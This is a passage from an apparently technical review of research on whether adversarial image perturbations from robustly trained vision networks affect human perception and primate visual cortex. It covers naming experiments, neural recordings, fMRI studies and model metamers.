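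*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a more geometric explanation. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. For example, if the second pixel is zero in every training image, the weight on that pixel never affects the training loss. Ordinary training can therefore leave the weight large, and an attacker can exploit it. If training also penalises sensitivity, the weight shrinks to zero without reducing accuracy. Shrinking the weight on a pixel that does distinguish cats from dogs would reduce accuracy, so training shrinks it less. The remaining gradient points along the directions in which real photographs differ from one another.

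For deep networks this is a hypothesis. Srinivas and colleagues tested it by comparing the networks' gradients with changes that would make an image more typical of real ones, which they estimated using a diffusion model, a type of image generator. As training put more emphasis on robustness, the gradients became more like these changes. With too much emphasis the similarity fell again, because the networks had become insensitive even to realistic changes and had lost accuracy. The similarity scores came from the activity of another network, AlexNet, so they are only indirect evidence about human perception.

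In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found that the connection also works in reverse. When they trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, the classifiers resisted attacks better.

### Naming animals after a brief look

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how such perturbations affect people. They computed the perturbations using four guide networks, all versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50. One had ordinary training (a training budget of 0), and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

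The 119 online participants saw one image at a time for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards. They then chose the best description from nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. An untargeted perturbation pushed the guide network away from the original category in the disruption condition, while the perturbation in the targeted condition pushed it towards one of the other eight.

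The main results are for perturbations with an L2 norm of 30, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of that size barely changed people's error rate, which was 13.4% with noise and 11.6% on unaltered photographs, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. With perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect.

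In the targeted condition, people named the chosen target about 60% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues compare this with the 11% expected from random guessing among nine labels, which is the right baseline if the perturbation only makes the animal unrecognisable. If the perturbation had no effect, people would name the target about 1.5% of the time, because errors on unaltered photographs total 11.6% across eight wrong labels. The result is far above both figures, so hiding the original animal can't explain it, although that might explain the extra errors in the 2018 experiment with cats and dogs.

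Blending in part of a picture of the target animal also didn't make people name the target more often than they did for unaltered pictures. Two photographs in this collection are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 allows a blend with roughly 23% of the target picture.

Targeted perturbations also worked on unfamiliar starting images. They succeeded 51% of the time on photographs of the same animals from outside the original collection, and 55% on arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. They could push people towards animals outside the original nine, such as koalas and zebras, and towards two animals at once.

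The disruption did not depend on brief viewing, since at a budget of 20 it was about as strong after 800 milliseconds as after 200. To allow for inattention, the researchers used easy trials with circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered randomly, and corrected for it. The average rate was only 4.9%, which would reduce a true 60% to an observed 58%, so the correction had little effect on the result.

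Training a network with a larger perturbation budget did not always make its perturbations more effective. With the network trained at a budget of 3, people first named the target more than 10% of the time when images were perturbed at a budget of 9. With the network trained at 10, this took a budget of 11. The network trained at 1 was much less effective. This resembles the rise and fall that Srinivas and colleagues found, although they found the fall on smaller images. Four guide networks are also too few to identify the best training budget.

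### Why a sister network is the fair comparison

Like Veerabadran and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a network the attacker had not used. They chose a sister network, which has the same architecture and training as the guide network but starts from different random weights. The attacker uses neither the person's gradient nor the sister network's, so a perturbation affects either one only if its effect transfers from the guide network.

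The sister also sets a demanding standard, because few systems should resemble the guide network more closely. For the network trained at a budget of 3, people needed perturbations about twice as large as the sister did to be disrupted at the same rate. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shortfall in monkeys, whose neurons responded less than a network had predicted.

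In the linear toy model, a factor of two could come from a smaller cosine or from lower overall sensitivity, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The gap is still much smaller than the one for ordinary networks, whose untargeted perturbations readily fooled an ordinary sister network but hardly affected people. Their weak effect on people therefore can't be explained by their working only on the network they were computed for.

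If networks are scored by how closely people match their sisters, the standard changes with the network under test, because each guide network has its own sister. If a network's perturbations did not fool its sister, people who did not respond to them either would match the sister perfectly. Raising the training budget from 3 to 10 left the match between people and sister much the same, but the perturbations swayed people less at a given length. A score based on the match would rate the two networks about equally, while one based on human susceptibility would favour the network trained at 3.

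### Putting the budgets on one scale

The Google experiments used L∞ budgets, while Gaziv and colleagues mainly used L2 budgets. To convert the first kind into the second, divide it by 255, which puts pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply by the square root of the number of values. For a colour image 256 pixels on a side, a budget of 16 levels allows an L2 length of up to

$$\frac{16}{255}\times\sqrt{196{,}608}\approx 27.8$$

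L2 length also grows with image size, and Gaziv and colleagues used slightly smaller images, 224 pixels on a side. The root-mean-square change per value corrects for the difference in size.

| Budget | Image side, in pixels | Longest L2 change | Root-mean-square change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels per value | 256 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 16 levels per value | 256 | 27.8 | 16 |
| L2 length of 3 | 224 | 3 | 2.0 |
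| L2 length of 30 | 224 | 30 | 19.7 |

The largest perturbations in the paired-choice experiments were therefore nearly as large as the ones that changed 90% of people's answers. But they came from ordinary networks, and people seldom misclassified the paired-choice images when judging single images. Even the 32-level perturbations of 2018, which also came from ordinary networks, raised people's error rate by less than 10 percentage points.

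The conversion is only approximate, because an L2 budget lets an attacker concentrate the change where it matters most. But this freedom doesn't explain the results, because Gaziv and colleagues' experiment also allowed it for perturbations made with the ordinary network. The experiment kept the architecture, norm, starting images and budget the same and varied only the training. It is the best evidence that the source of a perturbation matters more than its size.

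The norm used in training may matter too. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from networks trained against L∞ attacks were significantly worse at steering people than those from networks trained against L2 attacks. Perturbations from the L2-trained networks looked about equally effective to the researchers whether their size was limited under the L2 or the L∞ norm.

### Two tasks, two sensitivities

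Perturbations from ordinary networks had almost no effect on how people named images, but they produced a small, reliable bias in the paired-choice experiments. These findings are compatible because the paired-choice task is much more sensitive. Faint cat-like features can decide a paired choice, but to change the name someone gives, they have to outweigh the visual evidence for the original animal.

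A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a person names the target only when random fluctuation outweighs the original animal's lead. If this happens on 1.5% of unaltered pictures, the lead is about 2.18 standard deviations of the fluctuation. A paired-choice rate of 52%, which people showed at a budget of 2 levels, corresponds to a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations. The chance of naming the target would then be

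$$\Phi(-2.18+0.05)\approx 1.7\%$$

An increase of 0.2 percentage points would be too small to detect in the naming experiment. If the shift grew in proportion to the perturbation budget, it would reach 0.4 at 16 levels, and people would still name the target only about 4% of the time.

The same calculation gives a prediction for adversarially trained networks. At a perturbation length of 30, going from 1.5% to 60% takes a shift of about 2.4 standard deviations. If the shift is proportional to length, it is about 0.28 at a length of 3.5, the equivalent of 2 levels. People should then pick the predicted copy in a paired choice about 61% of the time, compared with the 52% found with ordinary networks. The exact number isn't reliable, because the fluctuation may differ between the tasks and responses may not grow in proportion to length. But detecting a nine-point gap would take roughly one-eightieth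 as many trials as detecting the one-point gap between architectures.

Gaziv and colleagues also attacked a single network instead of an ensemble, which makes transfer less likely. Their null result shows that an ordinary ResNet-50's perturbations can't override the original object, but people may still be somewhat sensitive to them.

### Has the image really changed?

One could object that these large effects don't show susceptibility. If a perturbation makes most people see a cat, perhaps the picture now shows a cat, and the people who say "cat" are right.

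Elsayed and colleagues defined adversarial images as ones designed to cause mistakes. They didn't define them as images on which a machine differs from people, because then no image could fool a person. They treated the label that people gave the original photograph as the right answer. This assumes that small perturbations don't change the true class, though they admitted that it is philosophically difficult to say what an altered photograph really shows. The assumption is safe for a vase that everyone still calls a vase, but much less safe when 60% of people name a new animal that the perturbation was designed to add.

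*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measures how often attacks on a robust network change what an image shows. It examines the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which attacks fooled a leading robust network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to name the object in each altered image. Judging by their answers, 727 of the images no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, most human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, and many of the images appeared to show that wrong class clearly. The rest were too ambiguous to identify.

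The study proposes removing such images from the benchmark, which would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. This is sensible if the aim is to stop penalising a network for agreeing with people, but it would be circular as a way of finding out whether people make mistakes. An image stays in the benchmark if at least two of the four raters, or one confident human, gave the original label. Most images that fool people are therefore excluded in advance, which raises people's estimated accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%.

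The size of a perturbation can't tell us whether it changes the picture's appearance or causes a momentary error, since people still see a dog after random noise of length 30 is added but may not after a computed change of the same length. Viewing time is more informative, because errors caused by haste should become rarer with a longer look. The disruption Gaziv and colleagues measured did not fade between 200 and 800 milliseconds, which fits a real change in appearance better than a momentary error. A further test would be to show people the original photograph beside the altered one and ask whether they wanted to change their answer. If they still said that the altered copy showed a cat, it would be wrong to call their answer an error.

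The objection is less serious than it first appears if the aim is to judge a network. Even if the perturbation really has turned a dog into a cat, it did so with a change less than a quarter as long as the typical distance between two photographs, while an equally long step towards a real photograph of the target had no effect. The network must therefore have learned something about which small changes matter to people. Human susceptibility is then better understood as agreement between the person and the network than as a shared fault. That agreement may still be local, since it is possible to build images that robust classifiers and people classify differently.

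Agreement needs careful interpretation because people had to choose one of nine labels and could not answer "none of these". When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs, people named the target 70% of the time, more often than for any other kind of starting image. Yet for some target animals, the resulting images often did not look convincing. With no original animal to compete with the target, a vague resemblance may have been enough for people to rule out the other eight labels. Dujmović and colleagues described this kind of educated guessing, which could also account for some of the 60%. An option to reject all nine labels would show how much guessing contributed.

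The objection does not apply to the Google experiments, because their 2-level perturbations left the vase looking like a vase, so the bias can't be explained as people correctly reporting a cat. The large effects from adversarially trained networks are much easier to measure, but they are weaker evidence about whether people respond to changes that leave the object intact.

### Using the perturbations to teach

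If perturbations can push people away from the right answer, they might also push people towards it. In *L-WISE* (2024), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, used adversarially trained networks to raise the score of an image's correct category. The perturbation and the original label agree here, so there is no question of whether people who follow the perturbation are making an error.

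In the first experiment, 62 people saw each photograph for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They were right 75% of the time on unaltered photographs and 84% of the time on photographs enhanced with an L2 budget of 20. Three standard tools for adjusting contrast and lighting made no significant difference, although they changed the photographs more on average, measured by L2 distance. The network's score for the correct category also predicted, better than earlier methods, which unaltered images people would find hard.

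The researchers then taught people to recognise four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. Trainees first saw easy images with strong enhancement, and over six blocks of trials the images became harder and the enhancement faded. The final test used only unaltered, randomly chosen images. Accuracy was 60% on moths, compared with 47% in a control group that trained on ordinary images, and 47% on skin lesions, compared with 38%. Guessing would give 25% on both tasks. Across all three tasks, accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than in the control group, and training took 20% to 23% less time.

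Enhancing the images and selecting easy ones both helped. Enhancement alone raised accuracy to 58% on moths and 45% on skin lesions, not significantly below the full method. People who learned from the altered images did better on unaltered ones, so the network must have emphasised something that real moths and lesions have, such as the spots on one species' wings. If it had only added a symbol for each category, the training would not have helped people classify unaltered images.

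The enhancements may work partly by removing image content. In one photograph of an antelope, the network blurred or nearly erased the buffalo standing behind it. Strong enhancement also made benign moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which exaggerates a real difference from melanoma but hides how varied benign moles are. The comparison with standard editing tools shows that not just any enhancement helps, but the main animal experiment did not test images enhanced by an ordinary network. Gaziv and colleagues' null result suggests that such enhancements would do little, but a direct comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from adversarial training.

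## Brain recordings

In the naming experiment, some people may have chosen the target animal by ruling out the other labels. Brain recordings avoid this problem because they don't depend on which label a viewer picks. If a perturbation changes the activity that an image produces in visual cortex, it has changed the brain's representation of the image.

Most of this evidence comes from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Researchers implant electrodes there and record neural activity while the monkey looks at pictures, each usually shown for about a tenth of a second.

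### Faces altered for monkeys and people

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) altered photographs of human faces so that the brain would see them as monkey faces. They also altered monkey faces and patches of noise so that it would see them as human faces. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and asked people online to sort the same pictures.

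The researchers could not compute gradients for neurons, just as they could not for people, so they fitted a model to stand in for the neurons. They recorded how 22 face-selective neurons responded to about 1,000 pictures, then trained a simple readout on top of an ordinary network to predict those responses. They changed each human face until the model predicted the pattern of firing that monkey faces usually produce. For comparison, they also made images by blending in parts of real monkey faces and by attacking an ensemble of 14 ordinary networks.

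The researchers trained classifiers to tell human from monkey faces by the neurons' recorded firing. The classifiers sorted about 98% of unaltered faces correctly. At the largest change tested, about 28 levels out of 255 (root mean square), they classified 19% of the human faces altered with the neuron model as monkeys, while people called 64% of such faces monkeys. Guessing explains little of the 64%, because blur, noise and similar damage made people answer "monkey" at most 14% of the time. The classifiers' figure may be lower because the electrodes missed many of the cells that people, or monkeys, rely on to recognise a face.

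Recording brain activity avoids making the viewer choose between labels, but the two-way classifiers also introduce a similar problem. They could label a response only "human" or "monkey", and they often chose "human" when monkey faces had merely been blurred or degraded. Yuan and colleagues therefore couldn't interpret their neural results in the monkey-to-human direction.

Perturbations from the ordinary ensemble had almost no effect. At the largest change, the classifiers classified 0.6% of altered noise patches as faces, compared with 0.4% of unaltered ones. But these classifiers, like the naming task, could miss a bias as small as the one in the Google experiments.

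Yuan and colleagues estimate that primates needed over 100 times more change than networks to switch category, but that ratio compares squared differences. In ordinary pixel levels, people needed a change of about 27 to call half of the human faces monkeys, while the ensemble needed about 1.4, a ratio of 19. The ratio was about 11 for monkey faces pushed towards human ones. Even these ratios probably exaggerate the difference, since the researchers could attack the networks directly.

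### Attacking a neuron without its gradient

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, also used a substitute model, but corrected it every day. They defined the sensitivity of a recording site i as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

Here rᵢ is the site's response, δ is a perturbation with an L2 length of at most ε, and σᵢ is how much the response normally varies between images. Dividing by σᵢ makes spikes per second comparable with the activity of an artificial unit.

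Finding the perturbation that gives the maximum is hard. On the first day, the researchers attached a readout to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with one output for each of 21 sites in a monkey's IT. The readout's weights were random, so the first perturbations were little better than guesses. They showed the monkey original and altered photographs, counted the spikes at each site, and trained the network to predict those counts. The next day they attacked the improved network, using new photographs, and repeated the cycle for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the shift caused by perturbations of length 1 grew 2.7-fold.

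The procedure needs only the neurons' responses. Better perturbations may exist that the model didn't find, so the measured sensitivity is a lower bound.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites, even though the researchers attacked those networks using the networks' exact gradients.

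At a length of about 4, altered pictures from a site's least preferred category produced as much firing as pictures from its most preferred category. At a length of 10, they produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. Most of the altered pictures still didn't look like that category. For example, an altered picture of a dog could produce more firing than the site's preferred objects and still look like a dog.

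All 21 sites were sensitive, so a few unusual cells don't explain the average. But the sites came from one animal, and each electrode picked up several neurons at once, so the figures don't strictly describe single cells.

### Moving several sites at once

A perturbation that raises firing at one site might also raise it at every other site, as a general increase in contrast could. In their 2025 recordings, Gaziv and colleagues tested whether they could shift the activity of a group of sites in a chosen direction without otherwise changing it. They worked with three monkeys and typically ten sites at a time. On the first day, they fitted an adversarially trained network to the sites' activity, and on the second, they showed the monkeys perturbed versions of new photographs.

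The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal variation, where four standard deviations cover about 95% of the normal range. This shift was about 2.6 times as large as the typical unintended one. One site that normally fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second averaged 514 when the researchers targeted it. They described the perturbations as nearly imperceptible but didn't test this on viewers. The perturbations also had to be tailored to each photograph, because the network predicted that adding a single fixed pattern to every image would have no effect.

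The network predicted the directions in which neural activity would be easy to shift but overestimated the size of the shifts. A simulation suggests that errors in fitting the readout could cause such a shortfall even if the network matched the brain perfectly. Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with units sampled from the network itself, then fitted and attacked them in the same way. The ratio of intended to unintended effects was still only a fifth of what the model predicted, even with far more fitting data than any monkey could provide.

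### Ranking networks by how well they control neurons

Comparing two networks fitted in the same way partly avoids this problem. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Both predicted the responses of face-selective sites to natural photographs about equally well. For each of five sites, the researchers used each network to turn ten photographs into series of 11 images, predicted to move the site's firing from below its original level to above it.

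| Monkey | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The figures are average correlations between intended and recorded responses, so they measure how steadily firing rose along each series, not whether it reached the intended rate. The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's emphasised local texture such as hair and fur. The researchers also made images that one network predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

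Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger comparison, with ten networks instead of two, and five macaques. Adversarially trained versions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer controlled neurons consistently, so the advantage of adversarial training is less likely to be specific to one architecture. Prince and colleagues published a fuller evaluation in 2026, which Reznik and colleagues cite for the same advantage.

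Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, summarise that evaluation and try to explain its results. Networks that predicted neurons' responses well did not always control them well. Those that failed at control tended to add fine patterns to images that affected neurons weakly. More surprisingly, some of these networks could still predict which images made by other networks would work.

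Their explanation is that predicting a neuron and controlling it test different things. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, with weights (1, 0), but a model fitted to noisy data gives it weights (1, 2), where the second number belongs to a fine feature. In natural photographs the coarse feature varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the fine one, independently, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The wrong weight then hardly matters, and the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at

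$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+(2\times 0.05)^2}}\approx 0.995$$

To control the neuron, however, the experimenter changes the image in the direction of the model's weights. A step of length 1 changes the coarse feature by 0.45 and the fine one by 0.89. The model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 2.24, but it rises by only 0.45. If a better network supplies an image that changes only the coarse feature, the faulty model predicts its effect exactly, even though it can't be used to generate such an image.

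Other evidence also suggests that perturbations discriminate well between candidate models of the brain. Before their main experiment, Guo and colleagues chose a network layer and an adversarial training budget for their substitute model by comparing candidates on three criteria: overall similarity to IT responses, accuracy in predicting those responses, and how strongly perturbations aimed at the layer affected IT neurons. The same layer and budget did best on all three, and the perturbation test appeared to separate the candidates most clearly. This test is the nearest neural equivalent of the proposal to judge networks by human susceptibility, although it compared only versions of one architecture.

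### Tests on models fitted to brain data

*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) compared more networks but recorded no brain responses to perturbed images. It used existing functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from four people who had each viewed 1,000 photographs. fMRI tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted readouts from 14 ordinary networks, plus adversarially trained ones, to voxels in regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and then attacked the fitted models.

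The models predicted real brain responses to new photographs about equally well. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Murty, 2025), a related conference abstract, reports correlations above 0.46 for every model. The models varied much more in their sensitivity to perturbations (a normalised variance of 0.025) than in their accuracy (0.002).

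All the brain responses to perturbed images are model predictions. Perturbations with an L2 budget of 5, or about 3 levels per pixel value, dramatically changed the predictions of ordinary models, although people in a pilot experiment could not detect changes of that size. Perturbations computed on one ordinary model rarely affected another, but those computed on adversarially trained models transferred better. With larger budgets, the adversarially trained models also produced perturbations that people could interpret. For example, perturbations targeting the face region made pictures look more or less like faces.

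McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that sensitivity is a stronger criterion than accuracy for choosing a brain model, and that robust models are better candidates. The wide spread in sensitivity between models isn't enough to support the first conclusion, since networks also vary widely in their number of parameters and nobody would rank brain models by that. The researchers reason that a good model shouldn't respond to changes people can't see, yet Guo and colleagues found that IT sites respond to changes people can barely detect. A model that responded to no small changes would do best on this criterion and still mispredict the neurons. A better target is to match the brain's sensitivity, which can't be determined from these models. A voxel pools many neurons, so it might be much steadier than the sites in Guo and colleagues' monkey, but that needs to be measured.

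The readout also affects the result. McNeal and colleagues made models up to 51% more robust, without losing accuracy, by predicting each voxel's response from fewer network features. A sensitivity score therefore measures the network and its readout together. According to the abstract, adversarial training lowered accuracy on brain data, but the longer paper describes the robust models' accuracy as similar.

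### Perturbed images in the scanner

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, scanned people while they looked at images with two types of adversarial perturbation, one computed with full access to a network and the other without it. The two types produced slightly but significantly different patterns of brain activity, although neither made people worse at categorising the pictures. This suggests that the visual system registers differences that don't affect the category people report. But two visibly different textures could also produce different patterns, so the result isn't evidence that the brain moves towards the network's wrong answer.

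*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks and the Human Brain* (2021) compared visual cortex with AlexNet. It used "adversarial noise" images, which look meaningless to people but AlexNet recognises as objects, and "adversarial interference" images, which people recognise but AlexNet misclassifies. In early visual areas, interference images produced activity similar to that for ordinary photographs, while noise images did not, which matches what people see. Activity in AlexNet's intermediate layers did not match the network's classifications in this way.

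This difference is weaker evidence of susceptibility than it seems, because an interference image is nearly the same picture as the original photograph and a noise image is not. Early visual areas would show this pattern even if they only registered edges and contrast. Recordings aimed at a particular wrong category, like those of Yuan and colleagues, are more informative.

### Why behaviour stays stable

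If IT sites are as fragile as the units of a robust network, it's puzzling that people recognise perturbed objects so reliably. Putting the results on a common scale makes this less puzzling, though the perturbations had different targets and the neural recordings came from monkeys.

| Root-mean-square change, in levels out of 255 | IT sites | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Firing shifts measurably | 51% correct when asked whether two images are identical |
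| 2 to 3 | The least-liked category drives a site as hard as its favourite | 52% choose the predicted copy in a paired choice |
| 6 to 7 | Firing exceeds the rate for the favourite category | Just over 10% name the target animal |
| 20 | Yuan and colleagues found that fewer than half of altered human faces registered as monkey faces | About 60% name the target animal |

People respond to perturbations, but they need larger ones or a more sensitive task. Guo and colleagues suggest that human recognition may not be robust, and that researchers haven't yet found the right perturbations. The naming results at 20 levels give this some support. Guo and colleagues attacked neurons by refitting a model to the neurons' responses day after day, and nobody in these studies attacked people as persistently.

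Their other suggestion is that the brain corrects errors across the population, either within IT or in areas that read from it. A simple calculation shows how pooling could help. Suppose a decision depends on the average of N equally sensitive neurons that all prefer cats to dogs, but each neuron is most sensitive to a different direction of change in the image. If ρ is the typical cosine between those directions, then

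$$\frac{\text{largest shift in the average}}{\text{largest shift in one neuron}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

If the directions are unrelated, the average of 100 neurons is ten times as stable as a single neuron, yet it keeps the full difference between cats and dogs. If ρ is 0.1, the average is only three times as stable.

But artificial networks also pool their units, and attacks still fool robust ones. The robust ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues used fell from 71% accuracy to 42% under attacks of up to 4 levels. Pooling would make people more stable than such a network only if the fragile directions overlapped less between neurons than between artificial units. Guo and colleagues attacked each site separately, so their results don't show whether this is true.

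Gaziv and colleagues similarly propose that many different states of IT may correspond to the same perception, which they call degeneracy. The large shifts in firing they found from barely visible perturbations fit this idea, but they didn't test what the monkeys perceived. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation of high-level visual cortex changed the perceptual choices of two macaques, so the explanation can't be that IT activity has no influence on choices. If degeneracy is right, only some shifts in IT activity affect perception.

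Random variation in firing might also protect behaviour. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding such variation to artificial networks made them harder to attack, because responses to original and perturbed images overlapped, though there was a trade-off with accuracy on unaltered images. Random variation could help protect against the smallest perturbations, but it's a poor explanation for protection against the larger ones, which pushed firing beyond its normal range, and the evidence for it comes from models.

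Recording neurons and testing behaviour in the same monkey could separate these explanations. Researchers could refit a model each day, as Guo and colleagues did, and use it to compute equally large image perturbations of two kinds. One kind would change the response of a single site, and the other would shift the whole recorded population from its usual response to cats towards its usual response to dogs. The monkey would report which animal it saw. If only the population perturbations changed its answers, pooling or degeneracy would probably explain why the single-site ones didn't. If neither kind did, despite large shifts in firing, the correction would probably happen beyond the recorded neurons.

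## Images built to expose disagreement between models and people

Tests of human susceptibility measure how people respond to changes that a network responds to. Because these tests start from the network, they miss two kinds of mismatch. The network may be insensitive to something that people notice, or its boundary between two categories may differ from theirs.

The linear toy model can represent both. If a network gives no weight to one pixel, its perturbations never test a person's sensitivity to that pixel. Category boundaries can differ even when the weights are identical. Suppose the person calls a picture a cat when its score passes 5, and the network does when it passes 3. The cosine between their weights is 1, so no network could do better on human susceptibility, yet the two disagree about every picture that scores 4.

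Trained networks are insensitive to some changes that people notice. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph without changing a network's hidden activity. They attributed this partly to the standard training loss.

Adversarial training can make this worse because it teaches a network to keep its answer for any change within the perturbation budget, even one that turns the picture into something else. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that did not change leading robust networks' answers, in some cases provably, even though human labellers saw a different class. A network could therefore produce perturbations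 that strongly sway people and still fail to detect changes that people find obvious.

### Model metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical if they excite each of the eye's three types of colour sensor by the same amount. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. Similarly, a model metamer is an image that produces the same activity in one layer of a network as a different image does.

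Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them by running a photograph x₀ through a network and recording the activity g(x₀) of one layer. They then started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce the distance between the two patterns of activity:

$$\min_x \; \frac{\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|}{\|g(x_0)\|}$$

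An adversarial attack also follows a gradient with respect to the pixels, but it is designed to find a small change in the image that causes a large change in the network's response. This search, by contrast, can change the image by any amount, as long as the chosen layer's response stays the same. In a network where information flows only forwards, two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer, including the final output, though they can still differ at earlier layers.

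Many images could expose disagreement between models and people, because models discard much of the information in an image. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 before the classification step has 2,048 units. If that layer were a linear function of the pixels, the image could change in at least 148,480 independent directions without changing the value of any unit. Human vision must also discard a great deal, but it may not discard the same information.

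Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network's responses to it and to the original photograph were far more similar than its responses to two random photographs, and if the network gave the metamer and the original the same label. People then saw the metamer briefly and picked one of 16 categories for it. The researchers did not ask whether it looked identical to the original, because people could tell the two apart using details irrelevant to recognising objects. If a network shared people's invariances for recognition, people should at least put its metamers in the right category.

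For ten networks with ordinary training, people recognised metamers from the early layers well, partly because these still resembled the photograph. Recognition fell layer by layer and was close to chance by the final layer. Many metamers from the late layers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result with sounds. The same was true of four networks trained without labels, so learning from category labels isn't the cause. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier to recognise. Relying more on shape therefore doesn't guarantee that a network ignores the same things as people.

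Every adversarially trained vision network that Feather and colleagues tested had more recognisable metamers than its ordinary counterpart, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. People still never recognised metamers from late layers as well as natural photographs. The remaining gap is probably larger than the scores suggest, because people can still choose among 16 categories when an image is badly distorted.

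A network's robustness is a poor guide to whether people will recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but people recognised the filtering network's metamers much more often. Differences in robustness among adversarially trained networks didn't reliably predict recognition either.

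### Invariances peculiar to one network

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise metamers made from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across all the networks and layers, how well people recognised a metamer correlated closely with how well other networks did. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities, because metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both people and other networks to recognise.

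If neither people nor a second network can recognise a metamer made from one network, the failure shows that the first network is unusual and reveals little about how machines in general differ from people. Perturbations that work only on the network used to compute them raise the same problem. In both cases, the remedy is to measure transfer to other networks as well as the effect on people.

People might also have invariances peculiar to each individual, but nobody can run gradient descent on a person's visual system to check. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system would have peculiarities like the networks', because changes in training and architecture greatly reduced them. Such peculiarities are therefore avoidable, but people may still have them.

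Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) searched for human metamers more directly in *MAME*. They gradually altered a photograph, using each participant's answers to find how far it could change before the difference became visible. On every trial, participants saw the original and the altered copy, then a third picture identical to one of them, and reported which one it matched. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 supplied the directions of change.

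People were less sensitive to changes in texture-like statistics from an early layer than to changes in those from a late one, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as weaker alignment in early processing. This need not contradict people easily recognising early metamers, because the two tests measure different things. Someone can recognise a cat in a picture that looks altered, and can miss alterations that change a network's response. The comparison between layers also treats one standard deviation of natural variation in an early layer as equivalent to one in a late layer, a convenient convention with no obvious perceptual meaning. The search covered only three directions in each of three layers.

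Passing the metamer test is weak evidence by itself. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass perfectly, since its only metamer of a photograph is the photograph, even though it would recognise nothing.

### How the search changes the score

A photograph has a vast number of metamers, and a search finds only a few of them. At the AAAI conference in 2023, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, showed how much a network's score depends on which ones it finds. They added a second term to the search:

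$$\min_x \; \frac{\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|}{\|g(x_0)\|} + \lambda R(x)$$

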